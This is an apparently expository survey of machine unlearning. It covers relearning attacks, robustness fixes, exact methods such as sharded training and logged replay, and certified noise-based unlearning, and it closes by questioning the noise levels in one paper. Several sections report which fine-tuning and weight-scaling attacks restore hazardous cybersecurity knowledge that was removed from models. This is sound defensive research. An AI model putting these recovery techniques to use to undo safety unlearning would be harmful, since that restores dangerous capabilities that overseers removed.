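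A longer attack supports this. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn a set of cybersecurity facts, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them for up to 100 passes, and tested it on the rest. The model unlearned with NPO recovered to 57.1 percent without SAM and 57.7 percent with it, compared with 57.6 for the original model. SAM helped on biology questions, but it only lowered the recovered score from 66.7 to 61.9 percent, compared with 64.0 for the original model.

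### Why distance is a poor guide

If small changes to the weights are easy to undo, larger ones might be harder to undo. Chen and colleagues tested this idea, which they credit to a 2025 paper by Siddiqui and colleagues. The proposed predictor of whether unlearning lasts is the distance $\lVert\theta_u - \theta_0\rVert$ between the unlearned weights and the original ones.

It fails because it doesn't account for which weights have moved. In the invented clinic model, erasing the memory moves $u$ from 8 to 0, a distance of 8. Adding 8 to a third weight that never affects the answer gives the same distance but erases nothing.

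Chen's group made this comparison on a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. They added random noise to every weight in its feed-forward layers, the parts of each block that process one token at a time. The noise moved the weights a distance of 404, nearly as far as the 443 of an actual unlearning method. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 percent, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. Fine-tuning on harmless text then lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points. Someone who looked only at the distance and the lack of recovery would have called this very durable unlearning.

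They also compared distance with relearning across 30 unlearned models that had not collapsed. A good predictor would have a rank correlation near −1 with the rise in extraction after fine-tuning, because more distance should mean less recovery. The correlation was −0.36. Without the models made by their own method it was −0.10, and for the larger of the two model sizes it was +0.13, which is the wrong sign.

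Cheng and Amiri found another problem when they interpolated linearly between the weights of an original model and its unlearned version. Forgetting did not build up evenly. A model could behave much like the original for most of the way and then change sharply near the end, and verbatim copying disappeared before knowledge of the content did. They also interpolated between unlearned models and retrained ones. For every method except NPO, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly, which they interpret as a sign that the two kinds of model work differently inside.

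Chen's alternative predictor asks whether the update falls on weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. For a weight $W_{ij}$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of its input on forget-set and retain-set text. The two importance scores are

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight of 0.5 whose input is four times as active on the forget set has $F = 2$ and $R = 0.125$. The predictor is the cosine similarity between $F$ and the squared weight changes, minus the cosine similarity between $R$ and those changes. Its correlation with the rise in extraction was −0.78, and −0.74 without their own method.

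The predictor distinguishes selective edits from diffuse ones well but can't rank the diffuse ones, as the paper acknowledges. Among the four standard methods on the 1-billion-parameter model, RMU had the highest average score and the largest recovery, while NPO had the lowest score and the smallest recovery, even though a higher score should predict a smaller recovery.

### Pruning the weights that matter to the forget set

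Forget-retain pruning uses the same importance scores to choose which weights to delete. Within each row of a weight matrix, it ranks the weights and computes

$$S_{ij} = \text{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\text{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\text{rank}(|W_{ij}|).$$

It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3 percent of those in the feed-forward layers. The last term favours large weights, because deleting tiny ones would change nothing. The setting $\beta$ protects weights that are important for the retained text.

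Fine-tuning on retained text barely moves these weights afterwards, because their inputs are almost silent on that text. The results below are for the 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU, averaged over three forget-set sizes. They use the extraction score and the fine-tuning runs from the earlier relearning experiments:

| Model | Extraction before | After retain set | After both sets | Usefulness before | Usefulness after retain set |
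|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 | 0.597 |
| Pruned, $\beta = 0$ | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Pruned, $\beta = 0.15$ | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.494 | 0.526 |

After fine-tuning on both sets, the version with $\beta = 0$ comes close to the retrained model, whereas NPO reached 0.331 and RMU 0.742. But the pruned model does not regain its general ability. Fine-tuning on retained text raised its usefulness to 0.464, while the same fine-tuning brought every standard method up to about 0.60. Pruning more lowers both extraction and usefulness. In an experiment with 20 authors to forget, deleting 0.5 percent of the weights left extraction at 0.163 and usefulness at 0.544, while deleting 10 percent left them at 0.038 and 0.143.

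On Qwen2.5-14B, pruning cut accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, and fine-tuning on retained text left it at 41.7. With RMU, accuracy was 47.9 percent before fine-tuning and 55.2 percent after. But pruning also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8 to 66.8, and its accuracy of about 42 percent on the cybersecurity questions is still well above guessing. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a penalty term added during unlearning. A weak penalty left the model highly vulnerable to fine-tuning, and a strong one lowered accuracy first on unseen questions and then even on the retain set.

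### Changing the less prominent directions

Xiao and colleagues look for selectivity in the activations instead of the weights. They record a layer's activations on the forget set and compute their principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction at right angles to all earlier ones that accounts for the most remaining variation. The first few components account for most of the variation and tend to represent what many texts have in common, such as topic and grammar. The minor components that follow carry details specific to individual texts.

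Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU mostly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. With a simplified linear model of training, Xiao's group derive that after $T$ steps of fine-tuning, the share of the change that has been reversed along component $k$ is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose fine-tuning has reversed 95 percent of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only about 3 percent. By this formula alone, an attacker could catch up by training 100 times as long. They argue that this wouldn't work in practice, because different examples pull the minor components in different directions and the pulls cancel out.

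Minor-component unlearning therefore removes the average activation and the leading components before computing the unlearning loss:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average, the other $v_k$ are the leading components, and $K$ was 8 or 32 in the main experiments. The loss can then reward only changes in what is left. They combined this with MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward layers to stop producing outputs that point the same way as before, and with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the gradient. These are the cybersecurity results under the 100-pass attack:

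| Method | Before (%) | After (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | n/a | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| With minor components | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| With CIR and minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 65.3 |

The combination of CIR and minor components withstands a long attack and preserves almost all general ability. Most of the gain comes from CIR, and minor components add little without it. SAM did nothing for NPO under this attack, but it gave the best result of all when combined with CIR, although minor components did better on the biology questions (26.4 percent against 31.4).

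The test is well designed. The attacker fine-tunes the model on some facts and is scored on others, and the two sets are chosen to share as little information as possible, so fine-tuning can't simply teach the answers. This partly makes up for the lack of a retrained model.

Xiao's group also tested their method against an attacker who pulls the unlearned model's activations back towards the original model's. They call this a stronger threat than ordinary fine-tuning, but it raised cybersecurity accuracy only to 28.7 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. It is also an odd threat to defend against, since an attacker who has the original model doesn't need to repair the unlearned one.

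### When measured resistance is enough

These repairs have two advantages over provable methods. They work on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most need little more compute than ordinary unlearning. They can also target a capability that no list of training examples defines, such as attacking computer networks. Without such a list, there is no retain set to retrain on and no reference for a certificate. MLP Breaking with CIR can run on a few hundred examples of the capability. Measured resistance is useful, even if it isn't permanent, to a safety team that wants to make a hazardous skill slower and harder to restore.

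The measurements apply only to the attacks used, and there is some reason to worry about others. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested representation noising, an earlier defence that scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful text. It held up fairly well against several kinds of fine-tuning, but became much more vulnerable when they shrank all the weights by 5 percent before fine-tuning, a step that a certified bound would have survived.

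Most of the newer repairs have faced a narrower range of attacks. The tests of UNDO, forget-retain pruning and minor-component unlearning all rely on fine-tuning, and Xiao's group says it has not tested quantization or adversarial prompts. SAM has also done well against adversarial prompts, but its protection against fine-tuning ranges from strong to none, depending on how long the attacker trains. The clinic can't rely on such results for the patient's notes, because it would have to know today how someone will fine-tune, round or merge the model in five years.

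## How can retraining be reproduced exactly at lower cost?

With exact unlearning, the clinic would not have to predict what happens to its model later. The methods that achieve it with less computation than retraining from scratch require the developer to prepare before training begins, either by limiting which parts of the model each example can influence or by arranging to record the run in enough detail to repeat it. They do not work on a model already trained in the ordinary way.

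### Sharded training

The best-known method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced. It has five steps:

1. Split the training data at random into $S$ shards, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without exchanging gradients or weights between models.
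3. Within a shard, divide the data into $R$ slices. Train on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, and save a checkpoint before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a query, let every model vote and return the most common answer.
5. To delete an example, find its shard and slice, go back to the last checkpoint before that slice, and resume training without the example.

The models for the other shards never used the example, so they stay as they are. The developer must also discard the old checkpoints saved after training on the deleted example began, since they still carry its influence.

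The retrained model in this guarantee is the one SISA would produce from the retain set, not a single model trained on all the retained data, which may be more accurate. Exactness also requires that the deleted example had no effect on which shards the other examples were assigned to. Drawing each example's shard at random satisfies this, but grouping examples by topic might not. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* that removing one example can change the clusters, and then the whole procedure has to run again.

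Suppose there are 100,000 examples in 20 shards. Deleting one example means retraining one model on 4,999 examples, about 5 percent of the work of starting over. Checkpoints reduce this further. Step $i$ trains on $i$ slices, so its cost is proportional to $i$. If the example is in slice $r$, the developer repeats steps $r$ to $R$, and the average share of the shard's training that this repeats is

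$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{r + (r+1) + \dots + R}{1 + 2 + \dots + R} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}.$$

With 50 slices, a deletion requires rerunning on average 0.673 of the shard's training. This is about 3.4 percent of full retraining, a speed-up of roughly 30. If the example is in the last slice, the speed-up is 510. Even with unlimited slices, slicing saves only a third of a shard's retraining on average, because the later steps use the most data and nearly always have to be rerun.

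The clinic would need to put all of a patient's notes in the same shard. If it scattered the patient's 30 notes at random over 20 shards, they would land in about 16 of them.

### Deletions spread over many shards

When several people ask for deletion, the developer can collect their requests and process them together. A given shard escapes $K$ random deletions with probability $(1 - 1/S)^K$, so the expected share of the data in affected shards is

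$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K.$$

For 20 shards this gives:

| Deletions in the batch | Share of the data to retrain on (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 64 |
| 60 | 95 |

At 60 deletions, almost none of the saving remains. Slices barely help by then, because training must resume from a point before the earliest deleted example in the shard. With three deletions in a shard and many slices, the developer repeats about 90 percent of that shard's training on average.

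Handling each request as it arrives takes a twentieth of the computation of full retraining, so 60 requests take as much as three full retrainings. Waiting and retraining once would take less. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three requests per shard. In their experiments with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.6 times as fast as retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, 2.5 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs, and 1.4 times as fast for 39 deletions from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

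They argue that real requests are rare enough, at around one per million examples. But the limit depends on the number of requests per shard, not the fraction of the dataset. At that rate, a billion examples would bring 1,000 requests, and keeping below three per shard would take more than 333 shards. A dataset of that size could probably support so many, at least for an easy task. If the developer can predict who is likely to ask, they could instead put those people's data in a few small shards, although that may make the models less fair to them.

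### Why small shards cost accuracy

With 20 shards, each model learns from a twentieth of the data. Each shard of the house-number data still has about 3,000 examples of each digit, and voting brought overall accuracy to within two percentage points of a single model's. Each ImageNet shard has about 64 photographs per class, and the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses fell by an average of 16 points, from 92.9 percent. Averaging the models' predicted probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the loss to 12 points. Even on the easy tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than five points.

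Starting every shard's model from the same pretrained model recovers most of the accuracy lost to sharding. When Bourtoule's group pretrained on ImageNet and then split a smaller set of images into 10 shards, accuracy was only about four points below that of an unsharded model. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, because the pretraining images influenced all ten models.

With 20 shards, a developer must also store 20 language models and query all of them for every token of an answer. Distilling them into one model would avoid this and preserve the guarantee, but the developer would have to repeat the distillation after every deletion.

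### Replaying a logged training run

Replay keeps a single model and makes its training repeatable. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, logs the following for every microbatch, a small group of examples that the program processes together:

- the identifiers of its examples, in order
- the random seed
- the learning rate
- the weight update it contributes to, and whether it is the last microbatch in that update

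The software versions, the type of processor and the numerical settings must also stay the same. Retraining must start from a checkpoint saved before the first use of any forgotten example, and that checkpoint must include the optimiser's state, such as AdamW's running averages of past gradients.

To process a deletion, the program loads the latest such checkpoint and repeats the logged run. It reads from a new copy of the data that lacks the forgotten examples, and wherever the log lists one of them, it inserts a dummy text with weight zero. The gradient for a batch $B$ is then

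$$g = \sum_{i \in B} w_i\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & i \in F \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The loss has to be a sum and not an average. If it were an average over four equally long examples, removing one would scale up the gradients of the other three by a third. If an update has no retained examples left, the program skips it, because AdamW changes the weights a little even when the gradient is zero.

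"State-exact" means every bit of the final weights and of the optimiser's state matches a reference run. Abdullah X produced the reference by running the same logged program separately with the forgotten slots set to zero. Every bit matched for Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters and for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on TOFU. In the largest test, which removed a random 5 percent of the examples, all 2,775,208,960 weights agreed. The two runs share most of their code, so the comparison could miss a bug in that code.

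The reference run leaves empty slots where the forgotten examples were, whereas an ordinary run on the retain set would fill every batch. On the smallest model, packing the retained examples into full batches gave final weights at a distance of 1.9 to 3.2 from the replayed ones. The empty slots don't make replay less private in any way that matters to the patient, because they reveal only how many examples are missing and where they were. The log still needs some care, because an identifier such as a patient number is also personal data.

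For the largest model, the log took up 4.1 megabytes, or 0.04 percent of one 11-gigabyte checkpoint, so nearly all the storage goes to the checkpoints. Replay saved almost no time, taking 3,136 seconds for the largest model, compared with 3,183 for the original run, and 1,715 seconds for the Llama model, compared with 1,723.

The reason is that random deletions nearly always include one from early in training. In a single pass over the data, $m$ randomly placed examples divide the run into $m+1$ stretches of equal average length, and replay can skip only the first. Even with a checkpoint in the ideal place, the expected share to repeat is about

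$$\frac{m}{m+1},$$

which is 50 percent for one example, 95 percent for 20 and 97 percent for the patient's 30 notes. Several passes make it worse. The Llama model went through its data five times, so every example appeared in the first fifth of the run, and even a single deletion would require repeating at least 80 percent. Replay does save time when the forgotten examples come late in a single pass. In one test on the smallest model they were all near the end, and replay repeated only 41 percent of the updates.

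All these tests used one GPU and one deletion request. Large training runs spread the arithmetic over many processors, where the last digits can vary between runs, and nobody has yet shown that this kind of replay stays exact there. The guarantee also covers only the logged part of training. For the Pythia models, that was further training on Wikipedia text after pretraining, and for Llama it was the fine-tuning.

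An exact method can also fail a benchmark. The replayed Llama model clearly failed TOFU's forget quality test, with a score of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, even though the forgotten authors had no influence on its fine-tuning. The benchmark compared it with a published retrained model from a different training run, and the original Llama model differed from that reference by almost the same amount. The learning rate was also very low, so the original model may have learned little about those authors.

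Old checkpoints also allow a method that needs much less computation but has no guarantee. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune an early checkpoint on the forget set, measure how its weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the final model. The amount of computation depends only on the size of the forget set. The subtraction is only a heuristic estimate, because the final model learned the forgotten data at a different point in training and alongside other data. Even so, the method often scores better than those that use only the final model.

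### Modules that a data owner can withdraw

A developer can also keep each owner's data in a separate part of one model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, do this with a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which ones process each token. For an input $x$ the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top}k} \text{softmax}(r_i \cdot x)\,M_i(x),$$

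where $M_i$ is the expert of owner $i$ and $r_i$ is the row of the router that decides how often to use it.

Training starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each owner then takes a copy and trains one new expert and its router row on 50 billion tokens of their own data, keeping every other weight frozen. Combining the public model with seven such experts gives a model with 37 billion parameters. No owner's data can affect another owner's expert, so deleting owner $i$'s expert $M_i$ and router row $r_i$ removes everything that came from that owner, without any retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

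The guarantee covers each owner's continued pretraining but not the public text, which shaped the weights that all the experts share. An optional last step weakens the guarantee. After combining the experts, the developer can tune all the router rows together on public text selected to resemble each owner's data. Every row then depends slightly on every owner, so deleting one expert no longer removes all of its owner's influence. Exact removal would require repeating the step without that owner, which takes up to 5 billion tokens. Skipping the step lowers the average score over 31 tasks only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

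Isolation also lowers performance here. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts averaged 47.8, while a mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data with twice the compute averaged 51.5.

The bigger limitation for the clinic is that an owner's expert can only be removed whole. If the clinic contributed an expert and one patient withdrew, it would have to retrain the expert without her notes. Giving every patient an expert would not scale. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separate parameters for each source are impractical when the sources are small and numerous, and that they prevent a model from learning general skills that draw on many sources.

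### Adapters that can be switched off or subtracted

Adapters are small enough to divide more finely. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S3T, which combines adapters with SISA's shards and slices. Within a shard, the developer trains the adapter in the model's last layer on slice 1 and freezes it, then trains the adapter in the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and so on downwards. If someone deletes an example from slice 3 of 4, the developer switches off the third and fourth adapters and can keep using the model without retraining.

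The remaining model is trained only on slices 1 and 2. Without the retained examples in slices 3 and 4, it matches a model trained on part of the retain set rather than all of it. A deletion from slice 1 would leave no adapters. S3T therefore trains several copies with the slices in different orders, such as 1-2-3-4 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2-3-4-1 copy loses only its last adapter.

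With 5 shards, 32 slices and 8 orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed retraining from scratch, but it required training eight copies in advance. On Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, training adapters one slice at a time gave about the same accuracy as ordinary adapter training. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 51.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 51.8 percent with ordinary training. However, the tests that tracked accuracy through a stream of deletions used image classifiers. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

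Kuo and colleagues handle individual users by subtraction. They fine-tune the base model $\theta_0$ separately on each user's data, record the change in weights $\tau_u$, and add up the changes:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_u \tau_u.$$

To delete a user, the provider subtracts that user's change, $\tau_u$. It doesn't store individual changes, so it first recreates $\tau_u$ by repeating the user's 20 training steps with the same seeds, software and hardware. The provider must therefore still have the user's data when the request arrives. Ordinary computer arithmetic can also leave a small rounding error after adding a number and subtracting it again, so strict exactness requires storing the sum in a form that avoids this error, such as integers.

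Deleting a user doesn't require rerunning any other user's training, so deleting 500 users one at a time takes about 500 short training runs. Retraining on the remaining users after each deletion would take about 125,000.

However, adding up many changes undoes the benefit of training. With 200 TOFU authors, the combined model gave the right answers no more probability than the base model did. SIFT-Masks addresses this by choosing a random sign for each weight before training. Each user's training can then move the weight only in that direction or leave it unchanged. A mask with one bit per weight records which weights a user moved, and the program applies that mask to the combined change when it answers the user's questions. This raised the average probability of the right answers to 99 percent. Earlier masking methods compare each user with the combined model, so every mask depends on every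 user, and deleting one user means retraining for all the others. SIFT-Masks avoids this because its random signs don't depend on anyone's data.

The masks for 500 users take about as much space as 16 extra copies of the model. Kuo's group tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and again the guarantee covers only fine-tuning. The method suits a service that gives each customer a personal model. It would help the clinic less, because a new patient has no mask, so the program has to use the combined model, which performs much worse.

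## How does added noise certify a model that was not retrained?

Certified methods accept a small remaining difference from the reference model and hide it with random noise. Suppose the clinic can prove that its unlearned weights lie within a distance $s$ of the reference weights. It then adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, describe this as the common recipe, with the noise set to

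$$\sigma = \frac{s}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this gives $\sigma \approx 4.84\,s$. The reference gets the same noise, so an examiner has to distinguish between two heavily overlapping distributions of possible models.

Only the noise along the line between the two centres hides the gap. But the clinic doesn't know the direction of that line without the retrained model, so it has to add noise in every direction. For $d$ weights, the noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With 20,000 weights, that is about 685 times the gap. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives a bound that includes this noise. If the unlearned weights are within $s$ of the best weights for the retain set, the expected distance from the noisy weights to those best weights is at most $\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2 d}$, so the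 method depends on proving that $s$ is small.

### A Newton step for convex models

Guo and colleagues prove such a bound for linear models such as logistic regression. For records $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, they minimise

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w \cdot x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where the last term keeps the weights small and ensures that there is only one minimum, $w^*$. The gradient is zero there. Deleting the last record takes its share out of the gradient,

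$$v = \lambda w^* + \nabla \ell(w^* \cdot x_n, y_n),$$

so the remaining loss has gradient $-v$ at $w^*$. A Newton step approximates that loss by a quadratic and jumps to its minimum:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}v.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining records. In least-squares regression the loss really is quadratic, so the step lands exactly on the retrained model and needs no noise. In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, which leaves a small gradient $u$ at $w^-$. Guo and colleagues prove that

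$$\lVert u\rVert \le \frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)},$$

where $C$ limits the gradient from one record and $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature changes. For logistic regression on records of length at most 1, the bound is $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, so doubling the dataset roughly halves it.

The method adds noise to the training loss, as a term $b \cdot w$ with a random vector $b$, rather than to the finished weights. Retraining with this term ends where the gradient of the ordinary loss equals $-b$. The Newton step ends where that gradient equals $-(b-u)$, where $u$ is the gradient of the noisy loss that remains after the step. Its result is therefore exactly the model that retraining would have produced with the random vector $b-u$. If the spread of $b$ is much larger than the length of $u$, the updated model is hard to tell apart from a retrained one. The random term must be present during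 the original training, so this method can't certify a model already trained without it.

The leftover gradients add up over successive deletions, and the developer must retrain once the total exceeds a budget set by the noise. In the worst case, removing the patient's 30 notes one at a time uses 30 times the budget of a single note, while removing them in one batch uses about 900 times as much, because a batch computes the Hessian only once. Guo and colleagues also compute a bound from the actual data, which was several orders of magnitude tighter than the worst-case bound in their tests. They found that unusual records are harder to remove. In a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, the oddly shaped digits needed the largest corrections. Removing a patient with a rare disease would probably use more of the budget than removing one with a cold.

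Guo and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier trained on a million photographs of scenes, using features from an image network that others had trained on public data. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, supporting more than 10,000 deletions before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. The guarantee covers the whole model only because the deleted photographs had no influence on the image network.

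The Newton step also needs the Hessian of the retained data, which the clinic may no longer have. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from a similar surrogate dataset and add more noise when the two data distributions differ more. In practice they have to estimate that difference too, and they acknowledge that this can weaken the guarantee.

### Why the bound fails for neural networks

The proof requires the loss to curve upward in every direction, which a neural network's loss does not do. For example, with a single weight $w$, the loss $(w^2-1)^2/4$ has minima at $-1$ and $1$. Retraining could end at either, so the gap could be 2 even if the forget set is tiny.

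The Newton step is also unreliable on this loss. At $w = 0.6$ the curvature is close to zero, so the step jumps to 5.4. At $w = 0.5$ the curvature is negative, so the step jumps over the hill to $-1$, although gradient descent would have converged to $1$.

The Hessian's size is a further obstacle, since it has $d^2$ entries, or 400 million for 20,000 weights and $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ for 8 billion. Some researchers have adapted Newton steps to neural networks, but Koloskova and colleagues point out that one such method assumes a smooth loss with a unique optimum and requires knowing the loss's smallest curvature there. Even without these difficulties, a single step may not be enough. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that, in high dimensions, removing one record takes at least two Newton steps if the model is to keep predicting well.

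### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues limit the gap between two models by clipping each weight vector, scaling it down if necessary so that its length is at most $C_0$. Two clipped models can't be more than $2C_0$ apart, however they were trained.

The simplest method, output perturbation, clips the original model's weight vector to a length of at most $C_0$ and adds all the noise at once. With $C_0 = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, each weight receives noise with standard deviation $\sigma \approx 0.97$. On a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 137, while the clipped weight vector has a length of at most 0.1.

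Noisy fine-tuning spreads the noise over many training steps instead:

1. Clip the original weights to length $C_0$.
2. Compute a gradient $g_t$ on a batch from the retain set and clip it to length $C_1$.
3. Take a step with learning rate $\eta$, and shrink the existing weights by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$.
4. Add Gaussian noise $\xi_{t+1}$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $T$ updates.

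Each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\text{clip}_{C_1}(g_t) + \xi_{t+1}.$$

After these updates, the developer can fine-tune on the retain set without noise or clipping for as long as needed to recover accuracy, because this is post-processing. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes noisy fine-tuning as the typical way to certify non-convex models.

Without shrinkage ($\lambda = 0$), the required noise is

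$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + \eta C_1 T)^2.$$

With shrinkage, for $\eta\lambda$ between ½ and 1, it is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{72\,\eta\lambda\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(C_0(1-\eta\lambda)^T + \frac{C_1}{\lambda}\right)^2.$$

Neither formula contains any property of the loss, such as its smoothness. In the second formula, the $C_0$ term shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the $C_1/\lambda$ term remains.

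### Why each noisy step brings the models closer

To see where the formulas come from, compare the clinic's run with an imaginary run that starts from the retrained model and uses the same retained notes. At first, the two models are at most $2C_0$ apart. In each step, shrinkage multiplies the gap by $1-\eta\lambda$. The two clipped gradients might point in opposite directions, which adds at most $2\eta C_1$. If $s_t$ is the largest possible gap before step $t+1$, then

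$$s_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,s_t + 2\eta C_1.$$

The noise then hides part of this gap. In the proof, hiding a part of length $a$ adds an amount proportional to $a^2/\sigma^2$ to the divergence between the two distributions. Because this amount grows with the square of the length, hiding the gap over several steps adds less divergence than hiding it all at once. For example, hiding a gap of 10 in one step adds 100 units, but hiding a length of 1 in each of ten steps adds only 10 units in total. Without shrinkage, the total length to hide is $2(C_0 + \eta C_1 T)$, and dividing it into $T$ equal parts puts the $T$ in the denominator of the first formula. The proof covers only the final model, so the clinic has to keep the intermediate ones secret.

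Any post-processing preserves the guarantee, but a noisy step also makes the two distributions harder to distinguish. Koloskova and colleagues show this most directly with a variant called model clipping, which clips the whole weight vector to length $C_2$ in every step before adding noise. Wherever the two models were before the step, the distributions of possible results overlap, and to the extent that they overlap, the result does not reveal where the model started. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, each step therefore multiplies the remaining $\delta$ by a number below 1. If $\sigma = 2C_2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that number is about 0.127, and six steps bring $\delta$ down to about 0.000004.

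Adding noise in instalments doesn't reduce the total. Multiplying the first formula by $T$ gives the combined variance of all the noise,

$$T\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\,(C_0 + \eta C_1 T)^2,$$

which for $\delta = 0.00001$ is always more than output perturbation needs for the same $C_0$. The benefit has to come from the training between the doses, which can repair some of the damage, and from shrinkage, which removes old noise along with the old weights.

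### What the experiments show

Koloskova and colleagues tested a network with about 4,000 weights on handwritten digits and one with about 20,000 weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They deleted a random 10 percent of the training data and reported all results at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. This is the number of passes over the data that each method needed on CIFAR-10:

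| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Noisy fine-tuning | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Noisy fine-tuning reached 40 percent accuracy in 10 passes instead of 18, but the relative reduction in passes fell to 23 percent at the highest target. All of these targets are low for CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks score well above 80 percent.

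In a second experiment, Koloskova and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 network pretrained on public photographs, then trained and unlearned only a small three-layer network on top of it. They reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10 percent faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, they reached 60 percent in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. The saving is small because the frozen network already handles most of the classification task, so retraining the small network also takes little compute.

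The published noise levels don't seem large enough for $\varepsilon = 1$. The shortest CIFAR-10 run makes this easy to check, because it has only one noisy step and the common recipe applies directly. Its settings are $C_0 = 0.1$, $C_1 = 100$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 200$, so the largest possible gap is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.001 \times 100 = 0.36.$$

The recipe then requires $\sigma \approx 1.74$, but the published value is 0.25. With the same $\delta$, a $\sigma$ of 0.25 supports an $\varepsilon$ of about 6.6, which allows an outcome to become about 700 times as likely. The settings for the longer runs also provide less noise than the recipe requires. This is a calculation from the published settings, not a result that Koloskova and colleagues report.

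The theorems are unaffected, but the timings are for a much weaker guarantee than the stated one. The comparison with output perturbation is also uneven, because output perturbation did get the full amount of noise.

### How much of the original model remains

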